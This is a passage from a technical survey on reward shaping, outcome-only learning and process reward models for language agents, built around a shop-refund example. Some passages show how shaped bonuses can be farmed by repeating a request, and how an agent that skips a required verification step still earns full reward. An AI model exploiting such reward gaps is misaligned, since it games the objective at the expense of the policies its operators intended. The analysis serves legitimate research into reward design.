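| Rollout | Outcome reward only | With the potential | Bonus for each request | Bonus for the first request only |
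|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one request, right order | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B: no request, right order | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C: one request, wrong order | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C with ten requests | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Any other potential would also give A and B equal shaped totals, by the theorem, because they start from the same state and have the same task reward. A shaping term with the guarantee can help an agent find a successful route sooner, but it adds no preference between two routes that succeed equally well. A term that adds such a preference changes the objective, so the theorem no longer rules out side effects.

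The bonus for the first request only, in the last column, produces the order the shop wants and removes the incentive to repeat the request, but it still lacks the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that one-time milestone bonuses avoid repeated collection but can still change which rollouts the agent should prefer. In the shop's case, the bonus makes one verification worth 20 percentage points of success. If so many customers gave up when asked for a photograph that the success rate fell from 90% to 75%, the agent would still score higher by asking, with 0.95 against 0.90. The size of the bonus should reflect whether the shop would accept that trade.

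Potentials can therefore help with only some underspecified steps. A good potential could help the agent learn from fewer rollouts that verifying raises the chance of success, when it does. If verifying has no effect on the outcome, the shop must change the reward itself to encourage it.

### The ideal potential

The guarantee holds for any potential Φ, however poorly chosen, so the choice of Φ affects only how the agent learns. Some reinforcement learning algorithms store an estimate of Q for each state and action and correct it with experience. In these algorithms, the potential acts as a first guess at Q. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent whose initial estimates are raised by the potential makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent that receives the shaping terms.

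The best first guess would be the true value function V\*(s), the expected total reward from state s if the agent plays as well as possible. Klassen points out that with Φ = V\* the shaped value of every state becomes zero, which makes learning easy. The average shaped reward for an action is then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r+\gamma V^*(s')\bigr]-V^*(s)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

which is the advantage of that action, measured against the best possible play. A best action earns zero on average, and a mistake costs the agent its full expected loss at the moment it makes it. The agent no longer has to look more than one step ahead.

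Using the value function of the agent's current policy as the potential gives the advantage under that policy. In this sense an advantage is a shaped reward, and the critics that GRPO removed were learned potentials. In the refund task, V\* is 1 until the agent chooses an order. Refunding the right one earns 1 − 1 = 0, and refunding the wrong one earns 0 − 1 = −1. Requesting the photograph and skipping the request both earn 0, because neither changes what the agent can still achieve.

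Nobody knows the true value function before solving the task, so designers approximate it. In one experiment Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, and each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random one otherwise. The potential was the negative of the remaining distance divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the penalty still to come. In a second grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had collected. A designer could similarly rate a service agent's progress by whether it has identified the customer and found the order.

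A proof that shaping is harmless doesn't show that it speeds up learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based terms with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally. However, they were much less sensitive to their weights, which matters when weights are tuned by hand.

### Potentials for language agents

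A potential may depend on the whole history so far, because the history is part of the agent's state. The history often contains information that the latest observation lacks, such as whether the agent has already requested a photograph. A potential may also depend on the number of steps taken, since the sum of the shaping terms telescopes as long as each point in the rollout has one potential and the last potential is zero. *HarnessMDP* proves its version of the result with potentials that vary by step. Its proof covers a controller for an agent's harness, the software that surrounds a language model and manages its work, while the model stays fixed. Its experiments set every potential to zero, so they don't test whether shaping helps.

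*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) prompts a language model for a value between 0 and 1 and uses it as the potential Φ, so a poor rating can slow learning but not change which policy is best. Text2Reward and Eureka, two earlier systems that also draw on language models, use general dense reward functions that the theorem doesn't cover, so a bad output can change which policy is best. The 2026 paper recommends that designers either use the potential form or explain why they need something more general. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) applies the same construction to a learned process reward model (PRM) for robots, which suggests how a PRM for language agents could gain the guarantee. The training reward would be the change in the PRM's score, with the score set to zero at the end.

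In practice, a model's ratings may vary. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* warns that the term is no longer strictly potential-based if more than about 1% of the ratings are malformed or out of range. Inconsistent ratings cause problems even when each is valid. Suppose a judge rates a state 0.6 when the agent arrives and 0.4 when queried again as the agent leaves. With γ = 1, the shaping term adds 0.6 and then subtracts 0.4, leaving an extra 0.2 in the agent's total reward. Storing each state's rating and reusing it avoids this.

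Developers also need to take care when they retrain the potential as the agent improves. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on a result by Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showing that invariance still holds when the potential changes over time. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* adds that such results require explicit structure and don't cover arbitrary bonuses that vary over time. The potential value subtracted when the agent leaves a state has to be the same value that was used when it arrived, even if a newer version of the potential would give that state a different value.

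### Inside a GRPO group

In ordinary GRPO, all rollouts in a group start from the same task, so a potential that ends at zero adds the same number to every rollout's total. Subtracting the group mean removes that number, and the standard deviation doesn't change, so the four refunds keep the same advantages whatever the potential is. The guarantee holds, but the shaping can't speed up learning because it has no effect.

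A potential can affect training only if the algorithm uses the rewards of individual steps, as the step-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* does when it sums normalized step rewards. *SocialRL* (2026) analyses a discounted form of this method for rollouts with a fixed number of turns. The average update points in the same direction as the exact update, up to an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the group size. In that setting, the theorem's guarantee roughly holds for large groups.

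When rollouts differ in length, as agents' rollouts usually do, the normalization alone can create a preference between actions. Suppose verification takes an extra turn, so that A and C have three steps while B and D have two, and the only reward is the final 1 or 0. The ten step rewards have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The formula subtracts the mean once per step, which gives the first step an advantage of +1.0 in A, +1.5 in B, −1.5 in C and −1.0 in D. The average advantage is −0.25 for verifying and +0.25 for skipping, although both succeed equally often. The shop's potential doesn't correct this because it leaves the mean at 0.2. A starting potential of 0.5, equal to the average outcome, would bring the mean to zero and remove the bias.

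Some implementations credit each step only with its own reward, so the later deduction that should cancel an earlier gain is assigned to a different action. With the shop's potential, the request for a photograph would be credited with 0.2, and the last step would lose 0.2 whichever order the agent refunded. The agent would learn to verify, as the shop wants, but only because the algorithm no longer optimizes the total reward to which the theorem applies.

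Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, used a reward of this sort for agents that predict their next observation. The potential is the accuracy of the prediction, and the agent receives λ = 0.1 times its change at each step. These terms can alter a rollout's total by at most 0.1. As Wang notes, the theorem doesn't apply, because the potential depends on the policy's own predictions. Nor does the small total prevent the enlargement that makes a small length penalty decisive. If every rollout in a group fails and the shaping terms supply most of the variation, the advantage is approximately

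$$\frac{\lambda(s_i-\bar s)}{\lambda\,\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

where sᵢ is the unweighted sum of rollout i's shaping terms, and s̄ and σ_s are the mean and standard deviation of these sums in the group. The coefficient cancels, so reducing λ to 0.01 leaves the update almost unchanged. Wang's implementation normalizes single steps, but the same cancellation occurs there. Agents trained with this reward and the usual division by the standard deviation collapsed, while without the division they matched the baseline. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, observed the same contrast with a length penalty, which is not potential-based.

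*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun et al., 2026) puts potentials into the advantage instead of the reward. It groups all visits to the same observation across the rollouts of one task and uses the average later return as that observation's potential, which therefore estimates the current policy's value function. It then compares actions taken from the same observation by how much each one changed the potential. This can credit a useful step in a failed rollout. For example, in a text-based household task where an agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet, opening the cabinet received more credit than a command that achieved nothing, even though both rollouts failed.

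The paper states that this use of potentials doesn't carry the invariance guarantee, since the method normalizes the differences and adds them to another advantage. The method also doesn't supply a missing preference between verifying and skipping. In the four refunds, half the rollouts succeed whether they continue from the start, after a request for a photograph, or after skipping that request. All three potentials are therefore 0.5, and the method gives zero credit to both verifying and skipping.

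## What is proved about inferring the worth of steps from final scores

A learner that observes complete rollouts but receives only one score for each can average the scores of all rollouts that passed through the same state, as PGPO does. Under suitable conditions, it can find a policy with nearly the highest possible total reward using only moderately more rollouts than a learner that receives a reward at every step. Determining whether a particular step was right is harder, and sometimes no number of scores is enough.

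### From totals to step rewards

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved the main optimistic result. They compare two collections of recorded rollouts, one with a reward for every step and the other with only the sum of each rollout's step rewards. The learning is offline, so the learner can't collect new rollouts and has to judge new policies from those an older policy produced.

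This works only if the old rollouts cover what the new policy would do. Jia and colleagues measure coverage with the ratio

$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\text{new}}(s,a)}{d^{\text{old}}(s,a)}$$

where d(s,a) is the probability that a rollout reaches state s and takes action a there. If the new policy makes a certain choice in every rollout and the old one made it in half of them, the ratio for that choice is 2. If the old policy never made it, the ratio is infinite and the records can't help.

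A stricter measure would compare the probabilities of whole rollouts. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions each, the state doesn't record earlier choices, and the old policy chose at random. A new policy that always makes the same 20 choices has a ratio of 2 at each step, but its rollout is about a million (2²⁰) times as likely as under the old policy. Jia and colleagues showed that the step-by-step ratio is enough for learning from totals, which researchers had expected to depend on the much larger ratio for whole rollouts.

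Their method searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards, added up over each rollout, best match the recorded totals. It then fills in step rewards on a second batch of rollouts and runs any ordinary offline algorithm on them. If the true reward function is among the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in a policy's estimated average total is at most of order

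$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(N/\delta)}{n}}$$

where H is the horizon (the number of steps in a rollout), N is the number of candidates and n is the number of rollouts. The cost is polynomial in the horizon: twice as many steps require about eight times as many rollouts for the same error.

The proof shows that a fitted reward function that matches the recorded totals must accumulate nearly the same error on every route to a commonly visited state. Without this constraint, the function could rate one step 0.5 too high and a later step 0.5 too low, match every recorded total, and then fail on a policy that takes the first step without the second. What happens after a common state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so the records combine many different beginnings with many different endings. If the accumulated error varied much between beginnings, no set of endings could cancel it in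 every combination, and the totals would fail to match. States where the error does vary are rare in the old rollouts, and the new policy visits them at most C times as often as the old rollouts did.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, give a more exact bound on the number of rollouts needed. Their algorithm needs on the order of CH⁴/ε² rollouts to come within ε of the best total reward, where H is the number of steps, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on the H⁴ in general. They compare this with an earlier lower bound of order H³/ε² for learners that see every step reward. If such learners can achieve that bound, a learner that sees only totals needs about H times as many rollouts, or 50 times as many in a 50-step task, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result assumes that the score is, on average,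 the sum of step rewards between 0 and 1, that the old rollouts cover the best policy, and that the learner's models can represent the true rewards and the values computed from them.

A similar result holds online, where the learner chooses which rollouts to collect. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) gave an algorithm that fits step rewards and state values together and needs a number of rollouts that is again polynomial in the horizon. They also showed that a more obvious approach can fail. If the learner first fits a reward model to the totals and then explores as if that model were correct, it can, in the worst case, stay in a region where it collects no useful data, however many rollouts it runs.

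### Histories and pass-or-fail scores

Language agents fit these assumptions poorly. The proof relies on many routes leading to the same state, but an agent's state usually includes its whole history, so each state has only one route. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each new token only extends the state, their coverage ratio becomes the ratio for whole rollouts. In the 20-step example, it would rise from 2 to about a million. A trained model does generalize between similar histories, but the stated bounds don't account for this. Ren and Xie note that a weaker condition, which takes account of the functions being learned, could replace the ratio.

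Many agent tasks also have a pass-or-fail score that isn't a sum of separate step rewards. Ren and Xie analyse the extreme case, in which an attempt scores 1 only if every step is right, like a combination lock with H two-way switches. A learner that is told how many switches are right can work out each setting by comparing averages, but one that is told only whether the lock opened learns almost nothing from a failure. With pass-or-fail scores from recorded random attempts, bringing the expected success rate within one eighth of perfect takes more than 2^(H−2) attempts in the worst case, which is about 262,000 for 20 switches and 268 million for 30. This is true even though the data cover each switch setting well, with each one appearing in half the attempts.

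The exponential bound applies most directly to hard tasks on which the agent almost never succeeds. An agent that already performs well has successes to learn from. For example, if it gets each of 100 steps right with probability 0.99, independently, it completes 37% of its rollouts without a mistake.

Totals can be much less informative than step rewards even when a task is short. Chen and colleagues constructed a two-step problem whose rewards follow a formula with d unknown parameters. The number of rollouts needed grows roughly as d² with step rewards, but exponentially in d with totals alone.

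### Faults that fade before the end

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies how well final results can reveal a faulty early step, in factory lines as well as language models. It distinguishes three kinds of supervision. Under outcome supervision, the learner sees each complete rollout and whether it passed. Process supervision also labels every step as valid or invalid, while partial supervision provides those labels only at every k-th step.

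Suppose a service agent misunderstands a customer's first message. The customer may correct it, or the agent may reread the order, so rollouts with the mistake come to look more like rollouts without it. Emadi assumes that at most a fraction η of the statistical difference survives each step, with η below 1. If Δ² is the difference just after step t, then at most η^(H−t)Δ² remains in the final results. The number of results needed to detect the fault with total error ε, the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates, is at least

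$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

The difference here is the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how easily samples can tell two distributions apart. For Δ² = 0.1 and a total error of 0.1, the formula gives these minimum numbers of rollouts:

| Distance of the faulty step from the end | η = 0.9 | η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 24 | 287 |
| 50 steps | about 1,600 | about 450 million |
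| 100 steps | about 305,000 | about 25 quadrillion |

Solving the formula for distance gives a "critical horizon", the greatest distance at which a given number of results could reveal a fault. Emadi calculates that with a million results, this horizon is about 110 steps when η = 0.9 but only 32 when η = 0.7. Doubling the number of results adds fewer than seven steps, even when η = 0.9.

The effects of some mistakes don't fade over later steps. If the agent refunds the wrong order and can't reverse the payment, every later state differs from what it would have been, and η may be 1. The bound then doesn't grow with distance. The bound depends on how easily later steps hide or repair a mistake, which the length of the rollout doesn't determine.

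A fault whose effect fades over later steps also has less effect on the final result. By the same inequality, the success rates with and without the fault differ by at most half the square root of η^(H−t)Δ². With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, that is about 1.1 percentage points for a fault 50 steps from the end and less than 0.1 points at 100 steps. A learner that can't detect such a fault therefore loses little reward by ignoring it, as long as the agent keeps behaving as it did in the data. Many small losses can still add up, and a better agent might benefit more from a good early step than the current one does.

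The bound applies to tests that look only at final results. Under Emadi's own definition of outcome supervision, the learner also sees the states in between, so it could work backwards, first learning which late states tend to succeed and then which earlier actions lead to them. This is one reason the bound doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues' theorem. Another, which Emadi gives, is that coverage in this setting worsens exponentially with the horizon, so the theorem offers no useful guarantee.

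Sampling more continuations from the same point helps less if their results are correlated. Emadi calculates that with a correlation of 0.2, 500 continuations provide about as much information as five independent ones. But when a model samples each continuation separately from an identical history and environment, the results are independent given that starting point, so this limit doesn't prevent repeated sampling from measuring how promising that state is.

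Intermediate checks reduce the number of stages between a fault and the next measurement. For a 50-stage process with η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 results, the critical horizon is about 47 stages, so the final result can't reveal faults in the first few. Adding one check in the middle puts every stage within 25 stages of either that check or the final result. Emadi proves that when η is the same throughout, even spacing is best for the stage that is hardest to assess. But a check can only reveal a fault that affects what it measures. For example, checking halfway through a refund whether the agent has found the right order doesn't show whether it verified the claim.

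### A verifier trained only on outcomes

A learner can also get better at judging steps without step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a finished attempt, write out its reasoning, label each step as valid or not, and predict whether the whole attempt was correct. The reward was 1 if the final prediction was right and 0 otherwise. Their method, TIPS, uses GRPO, which makes reasoning that leads to correct predictions more likely, along with the accompanying step labels.

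They explain the effect with an inequality from information theory:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

Here Z is the verifier's written reasoning, Y is the list of correct step labels, D is the true outcome, and R is the model's internal representation of the attempt before reasoning begins. The left side is the information the reasoning adds about the step labels. On the right, the first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning, the second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the verifier's error rate P_e, and the third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known.

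In mathematics the third term is often close to zero, because a solution whose steps are all valid usually has the right answer. Suppose half the attempts are correct, the verifier's predictions before it reasons are no better than chance, and its final predictions are wrong 10% of the time. The right side is then 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits, so the reasoning must contain at least that much information about the steps.

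The guarantee disappears when steps and outcome are only weakly related. Suppose half of an agent's attempts contain only valid steps and succeed 80% of the time, since websites sometimes fail, while the other half contain a mistake and still succeed 30% of the time. Even a verifier that knew every step label would mispredict a quarter of the outcomes. If the representation R contains no information about the labels, the right side is 0.99 − 0.81 − 0.80 = −0.62, and a negative lower bound on information guarantees nothing. Shortcuts have a similar effect, because if the verifier can recognize a wrong final answer from the answer alone, the first term is small and the reasoning doesn't need to examine the steps.

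Fan and colleagues' results fit this pattern. For one model with four billion parameters, TIPS raised the score for finding errors from 60.3 to 85.2 in mathematics, but only from 43.7 to 49.1 on agent tasks.

Even tight coupling doesn't guarantee a correct label for each step. The inequality concerns the list of labels as a whole, and if an attempt succeeds exactly when all its steps are valid, knowing that it failed already provides information about that list. In the refund task, the label for the order step determines the outcome, so the third term is zero. A verifier could predict every outcome from that one step and carry no information about whether the agent should have asked for a photograph. The strong mathematics result is therefore evidence that the training can produce a model that locates errors, which the theorem alone doesn't establish.

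### Step rewards that totals cannot tell apart

Some questions about steps remain open even with unlimited data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions can be distinguished using various kinds of data. A reward function is partially identifiable if the data narrow down the possibilities but leave more than one.

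Suppose a learner knows the exact total reward of every possible rollout from the start. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions give all these rollouts the same totals if and only if, on the steps rollouts can reach, they differ only by a potential-based shaping term whose potential is zero at the start. Such a term telescopes when summed over a rollout, which makes it safe to add but also means the learner cannot detect it from totals.

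Three step scorers for the refund task illustrate this, with γ = 1 and a state that records whether the agent has asked for a photograph.

| Step | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a photograph | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Then refund the right order | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Then refund the wrong order | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Skip the photograph | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Then refund the right order | 1 | 1 | 1 |
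| Then refund the wrong order | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three give rollouts A and B a total of 1 and rollouts C and D a total of 0. One is neutral about the request for the photograph, one rewards it and one penalizes it. A scorer trained to match totals could end up as any of them, depending on how training started or which patterns the model learns most easily. The proof by Jia and colleagues does not rule out this ambiguity. It shows only that the accumulated error at a common state is about the same for every route to that state, and an error that depends only on the state is a potential.

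If people choose between complete rollouts according to the Bradley-Terry model, Skalse and colleagues find that their choices leave almost the same ambiguity about step rewards as final scores do, with the added freedom to shift every total by the same constant. Comparisons between fragments of rollouts can remove this ambiguity, because labellers can compare a single step with another step or with an empty fragment. In theory, such comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. This assumes unlimited data and people whose mistakes follow the model exactly, becoming less frequent as the difference in reward grows. The frequency of mistakes then reveals the size of the difference, whereas perfectly consistent choices would reveal only the order.

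Skalse and colleagues note that this ambiguity is usually harmless when the aim is to find a best policy for the same environment. An algorithm that maximizes total reward would reach the same policies with any of the three scorers. The differences between the scorers matter when a developer judges a single step by its score, or when training credits each step only with its own score.

### A good policy without a verdict on every step

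One possible step scorer measures how much each action changes the chance of success. Jia and colleagues analyse this approach when the learner can start new rollouts from any step and average their results. They prove that using any policy's advantage function as the step reward gives the same best policies as the original reward. A new policy's average total advantage equals its average reward minus that of the policy used for the measurements, so maximizing total advantage also maximizes reward.

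Using the expected final reward after each action (the Q-value) is less safe, although Math-Shepherd scores steps in roughly this way. Suppose a service agent can pass a customer to a colleague, who succeeds 90% of the time, or continue and choose between two orders itself, only one of which is right. The Q-values are measured under a policy that makes both decisions at random. Passing the customer on gets a total of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 over two steps, where the second step is a closing message. Continuing and choosing the right order gets only 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, although it always succeeds. Advantages rank the two correctly, with totals of 0.2 for passing the customer on and 0.3 for continuing and choosing the right order.

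Even so, the advantage of the first step alone would be misleading. It is +0.2 for passing the customer on and −0.2 for continuing, because the policy used to measure it often picks the wrong order afterwards. If that policy always picked the right order but still made the first decision at random, the advantages would be −0.05 and +0.05. Both sets of step rewards lead to the same best policy, even though the signs for the first step are reversed.

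The optimistic theorems guarantee that a policy's total reward will be close to the best possible, but not that each step will be judged correctly. When a step doesn't affect the final reward, the guarantees hold equally whether the agent takes it or skips it. For example, an agent that always refunds the right order but never verifies a claim gets the highest possible reward, so it satisfies the guarantees as fully as one that verifies every time.

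## Learned step scorers, tested by letting them choose

The meaning of a process reward model's (PRM's) score depends on how developers build the model. Some train it on human judgments of individual steps. Others train it to estimate the agent's chance of success after each step, and others derive scores from the probabilities that two models give the same action. Researchers usually test a PRM by letting it choose among several attempts.

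### Labels from people

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark each step of a model's solutions to math problems as correct, incorrect or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels. A PRM trained on such labels outputs the probability that an annotator would call a step correct.

At one minute each, 800,000 labels would take more than 13,000 hours, or between six and seven years of full-time work. An agent's steps probably take longer to label, because the annotator has to read what the tools returned before judging what the agent did next.

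Scoring steps is also difficult because, as Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentPRM*, an agent's actions often aren't clearly right or wrong. A false line in a proof stays false, but an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can press "back" and lose almost nothing.

Human labels do have an advantage in the refund task. An annotator who has read the shop's policy can mark the request for a photograph as correct and the skipped check as incorrect, even though both can lead to the right refund.

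### Labels from further rollouts

Monte Carlo estimation replaces the annotator with the agent's own results. A developer takes a recorded rollout, returns to the point just after step t, and lets the agent finish the task K times from there. The label is the share of continuations that succeed:

$$\hat Q(s_t,a_t)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

where r_k is 1 if continuation k succeeds and 0 if it fails. The label estimates the step's Q-value (its expected final reward) under the agent's current policy. After training on many such labels, a PRM can predict the Q-value of a new step without running any continuations.

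Suppose the service agent can't yet tell two of the customer's orders apart, so it refunds the right one half the time. A developer runs eight continuations from the point where the agent has asked for a photograph of the kettle, and four succeed. Four of eight also succeed when the agent has skipped that request, so both steps score 0.5. The developer then runs eight from the point where the agent has chosen the right order. All eight succeed, so that step scores 1.0.

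The equal scores are accurate, because the photograph doesn't affect which order the agent picks. But such a score predicts success under the current policy and doesn't measure whether a step was proper. It also changes with the policy. If the agent later learns to pick the right order every time, the scores for asking and skipping both rise to 1.0, although neither step has changed.

Labels from so few continuations are also noisy. When the true success rate is 50%, a sample of eight continuations has exactly four successes only 27% of the time.

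Some developers use a coarser label that is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. Xi and colleagues use this label, with 16 continuations per step, in the Monte Carlo method they compare against. With that many continuations, a step from which the agent succeeds only 10% of the time is still labeled 1 in 81% of cases.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, avoids restarting the agent from every step. His system, also named AgentPRM, runs the agent on each task many times from the beginning and looks for rollouts that happen to share a state and an action. The label is their average discounted reward:

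$$\hat Q(s,a)=\frac{1}{|G(s,a)|}\sum_{i\in G(s,a)}\ \sum_{k\ge t_i}\gamma^{\,k-t_i}\,r_{i,k}$$

Here G(s,a) is the set of rollouts in which the agent took action a in state s, t_i is the step at which rollout i did so, and γ is the discount factor. The state includes the whole history, so exact repeats are uncommon. When a rollout has no match, its label is just its own result, and the PRM has to average results by generalizing across similar histories.

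Choudhury also trained a version on pairs of actions taken from the same state, using only pairs whose labels differed by a set margin. This version performed about as well as the one trained on single labels. In the refund task, this method would discard the pair that matters to the shop, asking and skipping, because both actions have the same label.

Demonstrations can supply a preference that outcomes lack. Choudhury's InversePRM uses no outcome reward at all. It learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's own by the difference

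$$Q(s,a)-\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

between the scores of one step and the next. If the data contain equal numbers of expert and agent rollouts, and the expert always asks for a photograph while the agent asks half the time, two thirds of the recorded requests come from the expert and none of the skipped checks do. The training therefore favours asking. In the experiment the expert was another language model, which provided 10,000 demonstrations of household tasks in a text game. Two rounds of training with InversePRM raised the agent's success rate from 64.9% to 86.6%, close to the expert's 91.0%. The measure was task success, though, so the result doesn't show whether the agent also picked up habits that have no effect on success.

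### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues distinguish a step's "promise" from its "progress". Promise is the Q-value, the chance that the agent will succeed after the step. Progress is the step's advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s).

Progress is calculated on the assumption that the environment responds predictably and the only reward comes at the end. The value of a state then equals the Q-value of the step that led to it, so progress is the change in promise from one step to the next. In the refund task, asking and skipping both leave promise at 0.5, so the progress for each is zero. Progress is +0.5 for choosing the right order and −0.5 for choosing the wrong one.

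This arithmetic is less reliable for a service agent because customers' replies are unpredictable. If the agent asks a sensible question and the customer answers with the wrong order number, the chance of success drops before the agent acts again. The subtraction includes that drop in the score for the agent's next step.

The PRM outputs only promise, written M_t for step t, but training penalizes errors in both quantities. Averaged over steps, the loss is

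$$\tfrac12\bigl(M_t-\hat Q_t\bigr)^2+\beta\Bigl[(M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat Q_t-\hat Q_{t-1})\Bigr]^2$$

where Q̂ is the label and β, which Xi and colleagues set to 1, is the weight on progress. If the model rates two neighbouring steps 0.1 too high, the second term is zero, because the difference between them is still right. If it rates one 0.1 too high and the next 0.1 too low, the difference is off by 0.2 and the term adds 0.04. The extra term changes which errors cost most. It brings in no new information about which steps are right, because it uses the same labels.

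Those labels come from temporal-difference learning, which corrects a model's earlier predictions by its later ones. The developer samples complete rollouts and needs no continuations. For every step before the last, the method computes

$$\delta_t=\gamma M_t-M_{t-1},\qquad \hat Q_t=M_{t-1}+\sum_{k\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}$$

and the label for the last step is the outcome reward itself. The number λ, here 0.95, sets how much later changes in the prediction count.

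Suppose a refund has three steps: a request for a photograph, the refund and a closing message. Before training, the model scores everything 0.5. With γ = 1 and the outcome replacing the last score, a success gives the closing message a label of 1, the refund 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.975, and the request 0.5 + 0.95² × 0.5 ≈ 0.95. A failure gives them 0, 0.025 and about 0.05, in the same order. Half of the rollouts with a request succeed, so the labels for the request average 0.5, as they do with Monte Carlo. The labels take less compute to produce than Monte Carlo labels, but they still estimate the chance of success after each step.

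### Scores from two models' probabilities

Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, test a way of getting step scores without step labels. A developer keeps one copy of a language model fixed as the reference, π_ref, and trains another, π_θ, on whole rollouts. Training adjusts π_θ until the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a rollout, multiplied by a constant β, matches the rollout's outcome reward. A rollout's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, so the total divides into step rewards:

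$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

These implicit rewards inherit the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues proved for totals.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, skip the training of a scorer altogether. When developers improve a model by reinforcement learning, most methods also penalize or limit how far it moves from its starting point. If training has fully succeeded, the probability of each action is

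$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\;e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty, and Q and V are values that take the penalty into account. Taking logarithms gives

$$Q(s,a)-V(s)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

so anyone who has both the finished model and its starting point can calculate the advantage of any action. Oh and colleagues named this quantity the "progress advantage" in June 2026. Earlier work had read the same ratio as a reward, which is valid when a model only adds text to its own answer. The replies of tools and customers break that reading, because extra terms for the value of the next state no longer cancel. The formula for the advantage holds in either case.

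Suppose training rewards only the right refund, with β = 0.1, and the starting model chooses at random between asking and skipping, and between the two orders. Training then leaves the probability of asking at one half, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The right order scores +0.07 and the wrong one −0.93. The table compares these scores with those from the other methods.

| Source of the score | What it estimates | Ask for photograph | Skip | Right order | Wrong order |
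|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People applying the shop's policy | chance that an annotator calls the step correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Monte Carlo | chance of success after the step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Change in promise | progress made by the step | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ratio of two models, outcome reward only | advantage under the best penalized policy | 0 | 0 | +0.07 | −0.93 |

A commercial model's training rewards much more than one shop's refunds. It may well have rewarded following written instructions, in which case the ratio could favour asking. Oh and colleagues show an airline agent that correctly refuses a cancellation its rules forbid, and the ratio is positive for most of the words in which the agent cites those rules. That is one selected case. More generally, the score can favour good or bad steps, depending on what the original training rewarded, which outsiders usually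 don't know.

The formula also assumes that training reached the optimum and that the user has the model training started from. Oh and colleagues admit that the first assumption is hardly possible to test from outside. They checked the second by training a small model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. With the true starting model as the reference, the score picked a successful attempt out of 128 for all 64 puzzles. With a related base model instead, it beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points.

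### Long rollouts

Monte Carlo labels require many more actions as tasks get longer, because there are more steps to restart from and the continuations are longer on average. Running sixteen continuations from every step of a 10-step rollout takes up to 720 further actions. For a 100-step rollout, it takes up to 79,200, whereas sixteen complete rollouts from the beginning take 1,600.

Restarting may not be possible. Oh and colleagues point out that an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't return to the moment before. A developer can copy a simulated shop and replay a step as often as necessary, but can't replay a conversation with a real customer.

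Both systems named AgentPRM reduce the compute needed to label steps by using complete rollouts. Xi and colleagues found that Monte Carlo labelling used 1.9 times as many tokens as temporal-difference labelling on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, where an agent moves through a small grid world. The difference is modest because these tasks allow at most 6 and 20 turns, respectively.

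Xia and colleagues use a tree search instead. For each task, the agent builds a tree of partial rollouts over 40 rounds, returning more often to branches that have done well. The results at the ends of the branches determine the value of each state along them. Rollouts that begin the same way share their early steps, so the agent runs those steps only once. The search runs only one simulation from each new state, and the researchers discard states with fewer than three visits because the values of those states are too uncertain.

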